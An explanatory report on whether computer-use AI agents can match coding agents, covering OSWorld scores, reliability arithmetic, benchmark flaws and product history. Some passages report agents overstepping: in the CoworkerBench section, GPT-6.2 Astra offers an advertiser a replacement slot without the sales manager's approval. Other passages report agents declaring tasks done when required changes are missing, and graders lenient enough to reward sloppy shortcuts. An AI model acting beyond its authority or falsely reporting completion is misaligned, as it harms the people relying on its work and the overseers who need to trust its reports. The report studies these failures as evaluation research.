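# Whether AI agents that operate a computer will match AI coding agents on arbitrary tasks, and how we would know

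## What computer-use agents are, and the claim made for them

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by reading the screen and sending mouse and keyboard actions. It is built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that accepts pictures as well as text. The agent works through the graphical interface (the windows, buttons and menus that a person sees and clicks), so it can in principle operate any program that a person can, including old office software that has no other interface. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, was the first leading AI laboratory to release a computer-use feature, in October 2024.

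By then, language models were already useful for programming as coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code. Coding agents work mostly through text files and a command line, where people run programs by typing commands. Some people expected computer use to make agents as competent at everything else people do at a computer. Two years later, developers and users of computer-use agents still disagree about how much of that has happened.

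### One small task, step by step

The research group Epoch AI gives an example task in its review of OSWorld, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for computer use. A slide deck is open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart to PowerPoint, and the instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." A person can do this in a few seconds, whereas an agent works through it in a loop.

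The harness is the software that passes the model observations, runs its actions and manages its memory. It first takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model writes out its reasoning, noting that thumbnails of the slides run down the left side of the window and that it needs to select the two at the bottom. Then it outputs an action. In the format described in Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, an action is the name of one of 17 operations plus the details. A left click might come with coordinates for a point 110 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 520 from the top. The harness performs the click and takes another screenshot.

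In the new screenshot, the second-to-last slide has a highlighted border. The model outputs a Shift-click on the last slide, which selects both. It then clicks to open the Slide menu, and after one more screenshot it can find the duplicate command and click that. If the next screenshot shows two extra thumbnails, the model saves the file with Ctrl+S. The loop ends when the model answers in plain text without requesting another action, or when it uses up its step budget, the number of observe-and-act turns the harness allows.

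OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides the same cycle into perception, reasoning and action. The software developer Willison (2024) explains in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that whoever runs the agent supplies the computer, and the model only returns commands for it.

At first, models had trouble clicking in the right place. Willison noted that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not give the screenshot coordinates a program needs to position the mouse. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical. Claude also received the screen as a "flipbook" of still pictures, so it could miss a notification that appeared and disappeared between two of them. Small text was also hard to read because harnesses often shrink screenshots before sending them to the model; the current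 tool includes a zoom action to help with this.

Speed is another concern. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) timed an open-source agent, Agent S2, on 37 OSWorld tasks. Model calls for planning and reflection took 75% to 94% of the total time, while the clicking itself took little. Anthropic has since cut the number of calls by letting the model send several actions in one turn, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot request. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure.

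### How a coding agent differs

A coding agent also works in a loop, but its inputs and outputs are text. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, published with the October 2024 release, describes a typical run on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. Given a report of a crash, the model writes a short script to reproduce it, searches and edits the project's code, and runs the script again, repeating until the problem appears to be gone. The grader then runs tests that the model has never seen, taken from the fix by the project's own programmers.

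Coding agents get much clearer feedback than computer-use agents. An error message often names the file and line that failed, while a click that misses its button may leave the screen unchanged. A coding agent can also write and run its own tests as often as it needs to, whereas a computer-use agent mostly has to judge from the screen whether an action worked. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling it to evaluate a new screenshot after every step.

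The two kinds of agent overlap, though. A coding agent could duplicate the slides by running a script that edits the presentation file, and OSWorld would count this as a success because its grader checks only the machine's final state. Several designs also fall between pure screen control and pure code.

A model can also be given the accessibility tree, a structured text description of a window's contents that operating systems provide for screen readers and similar aids. The model can then identify a button and its label without having to find the button in a picture. OSWorld offers the tree as an optional input, though Anthropic used screenshots alone in its 2024 test. The computer-use feature that GitHub (2026) added to its Copilot assistant reads an app's accessible content along with the image. For web pages, the equivalent is the page's own code. Anthropic now has a separate browser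 tool that reads and acts on the page itself, and Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* says this page structure helps the agent hit its targets more reliably than pixels alone.

An agent can also skip the interface and call a tool, by sending a structured request directly to a service such as Slack or Google Calendar and getting data back. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) explains that Claude's desktop products use a connector of this kind first, and the mouse only when there is none. The agent described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) could choose between a visual browser, a text browser, a command line and direct access to services.

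Even the first public demonstration mixed programming tasks with other computer use. On release day, Willison had the agent compile C programs and install software packages, as well as search his website. A modern agent that finishes a spreadsheet task may likewise have clicked through the menus or written ten lines of Python, so anyone comparing computer use with coding has to find out which it did.

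### The release of 22 October 2024

Anthropic launched computer use as a public beta alongside an upgraded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers could use it through the company's programming interface and two cloud services. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Companies including Asana, Canva and DoorDash were already trying it on tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. Replit, which makes a coding agent, was using it to check apps while the agent built them.

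Anthropic's stated aim was broader than any of these uses. It wrote that it was teaching Claude "general computer skills" instead of making a specific tool for each task. Until then, developers had made tools to fit the model and had to build a new connection for each task. A model that could use existing software without modification would not need that work. The company had some reason for optimism. It had trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and its researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. They published no separate measurement of that transfer, so the best evidence for it at the time was the model's overall score on OSWorld.

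Anthropic published that score together with one for coding. Both are history now, and current models do far better.

| Benchmark, October 2024 | Conditions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | screenshots only, 15 steps | 14.9% | 72.36% |
| OSWorld | screenshots only, 50 steps, improved prompt | 22.0% | 72.36% |
| SWE-bench Verified | edits and runs code, hidden tests | 49.0% | none given |

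Anthropic's score on OSWorld was roughly double that of the next-best system also limited to screenshots, which had scored 7.8%. The previous version of the same Anthropic model had scored 33.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

The difference between Claude's two scores is a poor measure of the gap between coding and computer use, because the benchmarks have different tasks and different graders. If anything, it understates how much better the model was at coding. Claude solved about half of the coding problems, which came from working software projects. It failed at least three-quarters of the OSWorld tasks, though most of them were small chores. According to Epoch AI, the college students who supplied the human baseline took a median of two minutes per task.

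The gains varied by category. With the larger step budget and better prompt, Claude's score rose from 24.5% to 40.8% on professional applications, but only from 7.9% to 10.9% on workflows that crossed several applications, where people scored 73.27%. The samples were small and the margins of error wide, but the workflow results matter more for arbitrary tasks because a large part of desk work involves moving between programs.

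Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. It also reported that while staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage, and in another session left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. In Willison's first tests, Claude searched a website successfully at the first attempt but failed to solve a Sudoku puzzle, probably more because of difficulty with Sudoku than with using the mouse.

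### The products since then

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, as a research preview on 23 January 2025, and replaced it with ChatGPT agent on 17 July. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) announced a separate model, aimed mainly at browsers, on 7 October 2025. On 24 June 2026, Google built the ability into its main Flash model for browsers, phones and desktops (Quiros, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, 2026). Coding agents also gained screen control during 2026. Anthropic added it to Claude Code and the related Claude Cowork on 23 March, OpenAI added it to Codex on 16 April (OpenAI, *Codex for (almost) everything*, 2026), and GitHub Copilot gained it on 1 October.

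### The claim

This report examines the claim that computer-use agents will become as good at any task people do on a computer as coding agents are at programming.

The case for it rests on an idea Anthropic set out in a 2024 passage about safety. Anthropic wrote that computer use mainly lowers the barrier to applying skills a model already has and does not fundamentally increase them. On this view, a model that already knows how to reconcile accounts or plan a trip should be able to do so once it has a screen and a mouse to operate the accounting program or the booking site. OpenAI made a similar argument for its "universal interface" of screen, mouse and keyboard, which it expected would let models use the many less common programs that nobody will ever build a special connection for.

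Agents may need more than access to the interface. In OpenAI's own trials of Operator in January 2025, the agent built a Spotify playlist in all ten attempts, but formatted text in an unfamiliar web editor in only four of ten. It found a concert hall to hire in three of ten attempts from a plain request, and in eight of ten when the prompt gave more exact times and pointed to the site's filters. These were only a few trials of an early model, but they suggest that some of the skill needed is specific to each program and doesn't come with a general ability to click.

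By autumn 2026, some people thought the question was settled. The education consultant Furze (2026), in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, wrote that with the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, computer use "has, for the most part, been solved", based on a few simple examples of his own. Ari Weinstein and James Sun, who lead OpenAI's computer-use product and so have a commercial interest in it, made a stronger claim in a podcast interview released in October and transcribed in Z Potentials' *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026). They said the agent can now do basically anything a person can do on a computer, and do it faster than an ordinary user.

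Anthropic also sells a computer-use agent and has been more cautious about it. In March 2026 it described computer use as "still early compared to Claude's ability to code". In its current documentation, it still warns that the agent is less reliable in niche applications or when using several applications at once, and that complex spreadsheet operations may take several attempts. Some of these warnings may be outdated, but the two companies still describe the same technology quite differently.

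Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether agents can reach that breadth at all, including obscure programs and jobs that cross several of them. The second is how soon they could do so, given that coding agents keep improving. The third is what would show that they had done it, which is hard to establish because important improvements can be small. Weinstein compared the latest improvement in OpenAI's agent to the difference between 97% and 99% reliability, which is hard to notice but matters a great deal to anyone who hands over real work. On OSWorld's 361 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about seven tasks, and Epoch AI judged roughly 10% of the tasks to have serious errors.

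## What could count as matching coding agents

Computer-use agents could match coding agents in at least five plausible senses, and the same agent could meet some of them but not others. An agent might reach the human score on a benchmark, handle tasks as long as the ones coding agents handle, finish a particular everyday job without help, or do a remote worker's whole job. People might also hand it work as casually as programmers now delegate coding.

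### Human scores and human hours

The easiest threshold to check is the human baseline, the success rate of people on the same benchmark. It depends on who was tested and under what conditions. Epoch AI suspects that the college students who set OSWorld's baseline spent much of their time on longer tasks learning unfamiliar programs. Epoch AI's two reviewers also disagreed about instructions such as "Align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right", which might mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. Someone who guesses wrong fails the task even if they use the software well.

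Practice also changes the human baseline. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), people did tasks on websites that the researchers had altered to make things go wrong. They passed 66.4% of the tasks at the first attempt and 75.0% when they repeated them straight away, so an agent scoring 70% would be above or below the human baseline depending on which attempt counts. A more extreme case is *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which put professionals into a simulated company for a working day. Those working without an AI assistant met every requirement on only 6.2% of their days. They were new to the company and the clock ran eight times faster than real time, so an agent could beat that figure without being very capable.

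*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and are given the same instructions and tools. A common standard would make baselines easier to compare, but an average adult is a weak standard for bookkeeping or video editing, which employers give to people who know the work. A human baseline also doesn't show whether an agent that outperforms people on OSWorld is far behind coding agents or ahead of them.

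Computer-use agents and coding agents can be compared directly by how long their tasks take a skilled person. If coding agents succeed half the time at programming tasks that take a skilled person two hours (a 50% time horizon of two hours), computer-use agents would match them by succeeding half the time at two-hour tasks in other software.

An hour of one kind of work may not be comparable to an hour of another. Epoch AI repeats the researcher Tamay Besiroglu's example that anyone who had measured AI by chess in the early 1990s would have concluded that it could do tasks lasting hours or days. Working time also doesn't measure how much context a task requires. An email takes minutes to write, and language models write fluent ones, but the Epoch AI author still had to answer many personally because the reply depended on an earlier conversation that the AI had no information about, or on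 whether the author wanted the job on offer. An agent could match coding agents on self-contained tasks of the same length and still be unable to answer all of someone's email.

### From one everyday job to a remote worker

Forecasters like named jobs, such as preparing a tax return, because they are easy to understand and fairly easy to check. But they have to decide which tax return counts, because a return for an employee with one salary is much easier than one for a freelancer with foreign income, and a demonstration will probably use the easier one.

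Anyone who delegates a recurring job needs the agent to handle every case, because otherwise somebody has to check every result. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests this on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for internal requests. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 through a command line succeeded on 78.7% of tasks. When given ten different cases of each type of task, it completed all ten for only 40.6% of the types.

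"Unaided" also needs a definition, since a human accountant would ask the client questions. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer workflows, includes a simulated user whom the agent should consult when records conflict or evidence is missing. Success at one job is also weak evidence of success at others. An agent built only for tax returns might pass without any of the general computer skills that Anthropic set out to teach Claude in 2024.

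Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, described a much higher bar, the "drop-in remote worker". This agent would go through onboarding like a new hire, message colleagues on Slack, use the company's software and submit code. It could also spend weeks completing a large project alone. Aschenbrenner thought models needed three improvements to become such agents: the background knowledge a new employee picks up in the first month, the ability to plan and correct themselves over long projects, and the ability to use a computer as a person does. He considered computer use the most straightforward of the three, and expected drop-in remote workers by 2027. He also thought companies would adopt them easily because they could fill existing jobs without any reorganization of the work.

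Computer use is only one part of this test, so an agent can fail it for reasons unrelated to using a screen. Barres and colleagues gave agents a day's work in one of 60 occupations, with other language models playing their coworkers. The agents used mail, chat and calendars through tools rather than a graphical interface. In one task, the agent was a television programming director dealing with a network broadcast that had displaced a local show. In two of three runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it.

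That model did best overall, completing 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs but only 50.0% in all three. Across all the models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was technical and 69.7% of those that depended on their relationship to other people. Barres and colleagues make this point by quoting the economist Luis Garicano's remark that "the task is not the job".

Coding agents do not meet this threshold either. Devin, a commercial coding agent, completed 35.0% of the same tasks on a single run. The drop-in remote worker is a sensible threshold for questions about the future of office jobs, but an agent could fall well short of it and still be as good at computer use as coding agents are at programming.

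The remaining threshold is behavioral, and would be met when people in other jobs hand work to computer-use agents as routinely as programmers hand it to coding agents. Routine delegation depends on speed, price and trust, which benchmarks often leave out. But it also depends on company security rules, habit and whether people have any use for an agent. Epoch AI cites a 2025 survey in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said that AI tools were not helpful, required or used for their work, while only 12% gave distrust as the reason.

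Delegation also depends on how easily people can undo a mistake, so they could give very different amounts of work to two equally capable agents. A programmer can test an agent's code and throw it away before anyone else sees it. In one run of the television task, the agent tried to withdraw its offer, but the email had already reached the advertiser.

### Four choices that change the answer

Every threshold needs a date for its reference point, because coding agents improve quickly. Aschenbrenner put GPT-4 at about 2% on the original SWE-bench, or between 14% and 23% with Devin's software around it, and a few months later Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about half of SWE-bench Verified. If the reference point is coding assistants as they were in late 2024, computer-use agents have to catch up only once. If it is whatever coding agents are current, they have to catch up with agents that are still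 improving. Suppose computer use follows the same path as coding 18 months later (an invented figure). It would reach the late-2024 level 18 months after coding did, but would never match current coding agents. Two people could then agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether computer use had matched coding.

The fixed mark, set by the coding assistants of 2024, is also lower than people may remember. Those assistants were not close to perfectly reliable, so computer-use agents could match them without being so.

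"Arbitrary tasks" can mean the average task or the kind of task agents do worst. An average depends on the mix of tasks, and even a mix of general computer work includes some programming. Software and databases make up 17.8% of the economic value that *OSWORLD 2.0* assigns to its tasks. Performance on the worst kind of task can be well below the average. In tests by Barres and colleagues, agents passed only 61.3% of the checks on discretion and fairness. Across 15 models, a general index of AI capability correlated strongly with results on most checks (0.87) but weakly with how well the models kept confidences (0.30). The second figure is based on just 36 checks, but it suggests that agents may not improve at every kind of task as their average rises.

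The conditions of a task can be arbitrary too. Yin and colleagues ran 519 web tasks twice, once on a normal site and once after a change such as a slow response, a decoy record or a false "Saved" message. The change lowered the success rates of six agents, all running models older than this autumn's, by an average of 22.9 percentage points. The agents failed about half of the tasks they had completed on the normal site. People doing a subset of the tasks had a 10.0-point drop on their first attempt.

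Coding agents cannot do literally "any task" even in programming. A fairer test would have someone other than the agent's developer choose tasks across many programs, and would report results for the weakest categories as well as the average.

A test could restrict the computer-use agent to the screen or let it use any means, including code. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. Yin and colleagues found that the same models scored 21 to 51 points lower on unaltered websites when they saw only screenshots than when they could read the page as text. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to services.

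An employer who only wants the work done has no reason to restrict agents to the screen, even if a coding agent can then pass the test without looking at a window. A screen-only rule is better for finding out whether working through the screen has become as effective as writing code, which matters most for software that can't be operated any other way.

Finally, success could mean completing a task half the time or nearly always, and it could count at any cost or only if the agent costs less than a person. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that one GPT-5 agent solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

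Price can change the answer just as much. In June 2026, the best configuration on *OSWorld 2.0* completed 20.6% of tasks at about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task. The tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Scores have since risen, and Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.33%, though without a cost. Epoch AI notes that the forecast *AI 2027* includes price in its definition of a "superhuman coder", which must be "much faster and cheaper" than the best engineer at an AI company.

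### How small errors add up

Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task. An agent then completes an n-step task with probability p^n. Agents take about 30 steps per task on OSWorld, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 on *OSWORLD 2.0*. With p = 0.99, an agent would finish about 74% of 30-step tasks but only about 4% of 318-step tasks.

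Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find the longest task an agent can complete with a chosen probability s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The last column below uses s = 50%.

| Success per step | 30 steps | 318 steps | Length at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 40% | under 0.01% | 23 steps |
| 99% | 74% | 4% | 69 steps |
| 99.8% | 94% | 53% | 346 steps |
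| 99.9% | 97% | 73% | 693 steps |

To have an even chance of completing a 318-step task, an agent must get about 99.8% of steps right, or make one error in roughly 460 steps. For a 90% chance, it must make only one in about 3,000. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.8% adds 20 percentage points to the success rate on the short tasks and 49 on the long ones, so an improvement that looks modest on a short benchmark can determine whether an agent is useful for long tasks.

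The formula passes a rough check. The leading agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* score between 79% and 83% on the original OSWorld. Over 30 steps, that implies a success rate of a little over 99% per step, which predicts a success rate between 8% and 14% over 318 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9%. The two sets of tasks differ in much more than length, so the agreement may be partly luck. The number of steps also depends on the harness. When Claude Opus 4.8 could send several actions at once, it made 482 tool calls in 103 turns.

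The formula underestimates how often agents succeed when they notice and repair their errors. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps but catches four in five errors before they do harm. Only 0.2% of steps then ruin the task, and the chance of finishing 318 steps rises from 4% to 53%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls p^n "only a baseline" and uses a model with separate chances of making an error, recovering from it and failing because of it. In that model, whether an agent survives a long run depends mainly on how often it detects errors and recovers.

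Agents sometimes recover from errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error and in 20.6% of those where they repaired none. The formula would predict zero for both groups. Runs where agents repaired only some of the errors had a completion rate of 18.0%, no better than those where they repaired none. These figures may exaggerate the value of repair, because errors in easy tasks are probably easier to fix.

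The formula overestimates the chance of success when errors go unnoticed. An undetected error can make later steps more likely to fail, and counting only visible slips, such as missed clicks, gives too high an estimate of p. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports that failures in computer-use workflows of more than 60 steps come mostly from wrong decisions that trigger no warning on the screen. These spread for a median of 17 steps, and 60.0% surfaced only at the final step.

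Yin and colleagues saw something similar on their altered websites. In 75% of the six agents' failures, the agent declared the run finished when a required change was missing. When a site falsely reported that a change had succeeded, the agents failed 70% of the time, though they could have found the problem by checking the data again. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair.

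Sinha and colleagues isolated one way that errors lead to more errors. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked for a running total as words arrived. When they planted mistakes in the record of earlier answers, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect. But reasoning does not by itself correct a wrong figure that an agent has already typed into a spreadsheet, and later steps may depend on that figure.

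Researchers do not yet know the combined result of these effects at high reliability. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its time horizon at 99% reliability would then be about 1/70 of its horizon at 50%. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord wrote that a later analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that the failure rate falls as the task proceeds. If so, agents would succeed more often than a constant rate implies on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, but less often on shorter ones.

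For an agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks, a constant failure rate implies 99% reliability on tasks of up to about nine minutes, while Hamilton's typical estimate implies about half a minute. Another curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives a length 20 times Hamilton's. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats longer tasks as harder, without modelling their steps, and explains the data about as well.

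Failures also cluster in particular tasks. The GPT-5 agent tested by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues succeeded in 57.6% of single runs. If every run had the same independent chance of success, the agent would succeed three times in a row on 19% of tasks, but it did so on 45.4%. Clearer instructions raised that figure by 12 points. The agent completes some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so people who learn which tasks it can do reliably could delegate a good deal of work to it, even while it remains unreliable on arbitrary tasks.

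### Evidence for each threshold

| Threshold | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Human baseline on a benchmark | Scores for agents and people on the same tasks, with details of the people's experience, time limits and number of attempts |
| Equal success at equal human time | Timings of skilled people and repeated agent runs, both in programming and in other software, at several success rates |
| A named everyday job, unaided | Many varied cases from start to finish, with a record of every question and correction |
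| A remote worker's job | Weeks of work in a real or realistic organization, including colleagues, changing priorities and limits on authority |
| Routine delegation | Usage records for both kinds of agent, including how often people check or redo the work and what it costs |

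## Short benchmark tasks: from 15% to above the human baseline

Leading agents have now passed the human baseline on OSWorld, the test Anthropic used for its October 2024 release. How much we can conclude from that depends on the tasks, the people who set the baseline, and how a script decides whether an agent has succeeded.

### How OSWorld sets a task and checks it

*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The programs include the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice suite, an email program, an image editor, a media player and a code editor, along with basic tools such as the file manager and terminal. About 27% of the tasks involve more than one program. Nine computer science students spent roughly 1,800 hours on the set, taking many of the ideas from forums, tutorials and how-to videos. Eight tasks use Google Drive and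 often fail to start properly, so XLANG Lab, on its *OSWorld* project page, lets testers leave them out, and most report results on the other 361.

One task asks the agent to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet with recent transactions. A configuration file sets up a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset after each run, by downloading the spreadsheet and several images of receipts to the desktop and opening the spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc. The agent has to read the receipts and enter the transactions in the right cells. It ends the run by outputting DONE, or FAIL if it judges the task impossible.

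A script then brings the spreadsheet window to the front, copies the file out of the virtual machine and fetches a correct version that the authors prepared. A function compares the two files, using approximate matching on specified ranges of cells such as A1 to A8. The agent scores 1 if they match, and on some tasks it can score a fraction for partial success.

Such scripts need few resources to run and produce the same result every time, but they test only what their writers thought to test. Another task asks the agent to delete any cookies saved by Amazon. In the simplified form printed in the paper, the script passes the agent if no cookies from amazon.com remain. It would also pass an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser, logging the user out of every other site.

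Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, usually because they are based on forum requests for features that the program lacks. The right response to these tasks is FAIL, so an agent that always output FAIL would score about 8%. In April 2024, the best agent working from screenshots alone scored 5.8%.

### The people behind the 72%

An earlier version of *OSWorld* (2024) describes the benchmark's human test. The participants were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or programs before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, or 267 of 369. Their median time was 112 seconds, though a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. On 100 tasks from WebArena, an older benchmark that uses only websites, people tested in the same way completed 88%, with a median time of 35 seconds.

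The students did about equally well in all five task categories, scoring between 70.5% and 75.0%. GPT-4, the best agent at the time, scored 27% on professional programs but only 3% on tasks that involved several programs.

Computer science students failed more than a quarter of the tasks, which is surprising because most of the tasks were short. Epoch AI assumes that ambiguous instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks caused the failures. People who knew the software and had a reason to try would probably have done better. XLANG Lab has repaired many of the tasks since 2024, but developers still compare their agents with the old figure, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* did in March 2026. An agent that scores above 72% has therefore done better than people new to the software did on an earlier version of the test with more errors.

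### Scores since 2024

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results that XLANG Lab has verified, and Steel.dev collects developers' self-reported scores. The table gives the main steps. XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, in July 2025, so the first four rows come from a somewhat different test.

| Date | Model | Conditions | Score | Source of score |
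|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | text description of the window, 15 steps | 12.2% | benchmark's authors |
| April 2024 | Gemini Pro Vision | screenshots, 15 steps | 5.8% | benchmark's authors |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | screenshots, 15 steps | 14.9% | Anthropic |
| January 2025 | Computer-Using Agent | screenshots | 38.1% | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 steps, average of four runs | 61.4% | Anthropic |
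| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | not stated | 72.7% | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | screenshots | 75.0% | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 steps, revised harness | 83.4% | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | mouse and keyboard only, 100 steps, one run | 86.0% | verified by XLANG Lab |

The date agents passed the human baseline depends on which results count. The AGI Company reported 76.3% in October 2025 for an agent trained partly on OSWorld's own virtual machines. In December, XLANG Lab verified a score of 72.6% for a system from Simular, which could run code and made ten attempts at each task before choosing one. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first general model from a leading laboratory to pass the baseline, in February 2026, by about one task. In verified results for models using only the mouse and keyboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 just missed the baseline in March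 with 72.1%, and two models passed it on 20 April.

The top scores have changed little since August. Alibaba reported 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, level with Fable 5, and Steel.dev's list had no higher score in October. The highest verified result of any kind is 90.2%, from July, for an Intelligence Indeed agent that could also run code. Developers have begun to use a harder test, OSWorld 2.0, which OpenAI used for the computer-use score in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

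Small differences between these scores mean little, because the test conditions can matter as much as the model. In verified runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Changes to the harness have a similar effect. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.8 system card, quoted by Vellum, that it had fixed a bug in the zoom tool and let the model produce up to eight times as much text per turn. With no change to the models themselves, Claude Mythos Preview rose from 79.6% to 85.4% on the revised harness, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5%, more than six points above its verified result in March.

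Chance can move a score by a point or two. Ten runs of one Simular agent had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. In August, Fable 5 beat Claude Opus 5 by 2.6 points, or about nine tasks, but each was run only once. Neither chance nor the harness comes close to explaining the rise from 15% to 86%.

### What the agents got better at

The models that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 misplaced their clicks, tended to repeat the same action, and had trouble when an unexpected window appeared.

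Results from July 2025 suggest that the misplaced clicks mattered a lot. XLANG Lab tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with no special training for computer use, and it scored 23.0% with 100 steps. When o3 chose the actions and Jedi-7B, a small model trained to locate things on a screen, supplied the coordinates, the pair scored 51.0%, also with 100 steps and without a code tool. The two harnesses may have differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment. But the results support Anthropic's 2024 view that models already had many of the necessary skills and mainly lacked a way to apply them through the screen.

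Agents that click accurately can still fail in other ways. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded failures from OSWorld and four web benchmarks and judged 122 to be the agent's fault. Only nine of those came from clicking the wrong place or choosing the wrong control. In 36, the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen still showed "No Results". Another 43 were planning failures, such as ignoring part of the instruction or looping without making progress.

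The reviewers often disagreed about the cause of a failure, and the web runs came from a 2025 collection, so the exact shares may not apply to current agents. But they fit the evidence from longer tasks, which suggests that agents fail mostly through errors they don't notice.

### Faulty tasks and faulty checks

Xie and colleagues put OSWorld through four rounds of checks before releasing it, but users later reported about 300 problems. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent two months fixing them. Some websites had changed or started blocking automated visitors. In other cases, an agent had found a valid solution that the authors had not considered. They had marked one task as impossible because VS Code has no built-in setting for a background image, but an agent could install an extension that adds one.

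XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the scripts and edited instructions only when it had to, but Epoch AI found that the July update had changed most of the instructions and that about another 10% had changed since. Either way, some of the apparent progress between early and late 2025 may come from fixes to the benchmark. Rerunning an old model today may also give a different score from the published one.

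Epoch AI's review came after that update, when the best scores were close to 70%. One reviewer classified every task and a second checked a random sample. They found serious errors in roughly 10% of tasks, which they considered normal for AI benchmarks. Some scripts were too strict. In one task, the agent has to find rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires both times to be noon, which isn't in the instruction. Other scripts were too lenient. When a user asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet shown at 260%, the script accepts any lower zoom level, including an unreadable 10%. In another task, the answer key is wrong.

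A further 10% or so of tasks use live websites, so their difficulty can change even if nobody edits the tasks. The script for a task about finding a cheap New York hotel looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass.

Many instructions are also ambiguous. The reviewers could usually reach the expected answer with a reasonable guess, but they were surprised by how often guessing was the hardest part. They disagreed less about familiar kinds of work, since people who know how slides or spreadsheets usually look are better at inferring what someone wants. An agent needs this skill to work as an assistant, but it can improve at it without getting better at operating software.

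To measure directly how often tasks were wrongly recorded as failures, Dong and colleagues had two AI models examine each of the 150 recorded failures. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every case where the models disagreed. Dong and colleagues concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The agent had in fact done the task in 10.7% of the 150 cases, and the task was impossible in 4.7%.

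| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Task actually done | Task impossible as set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |

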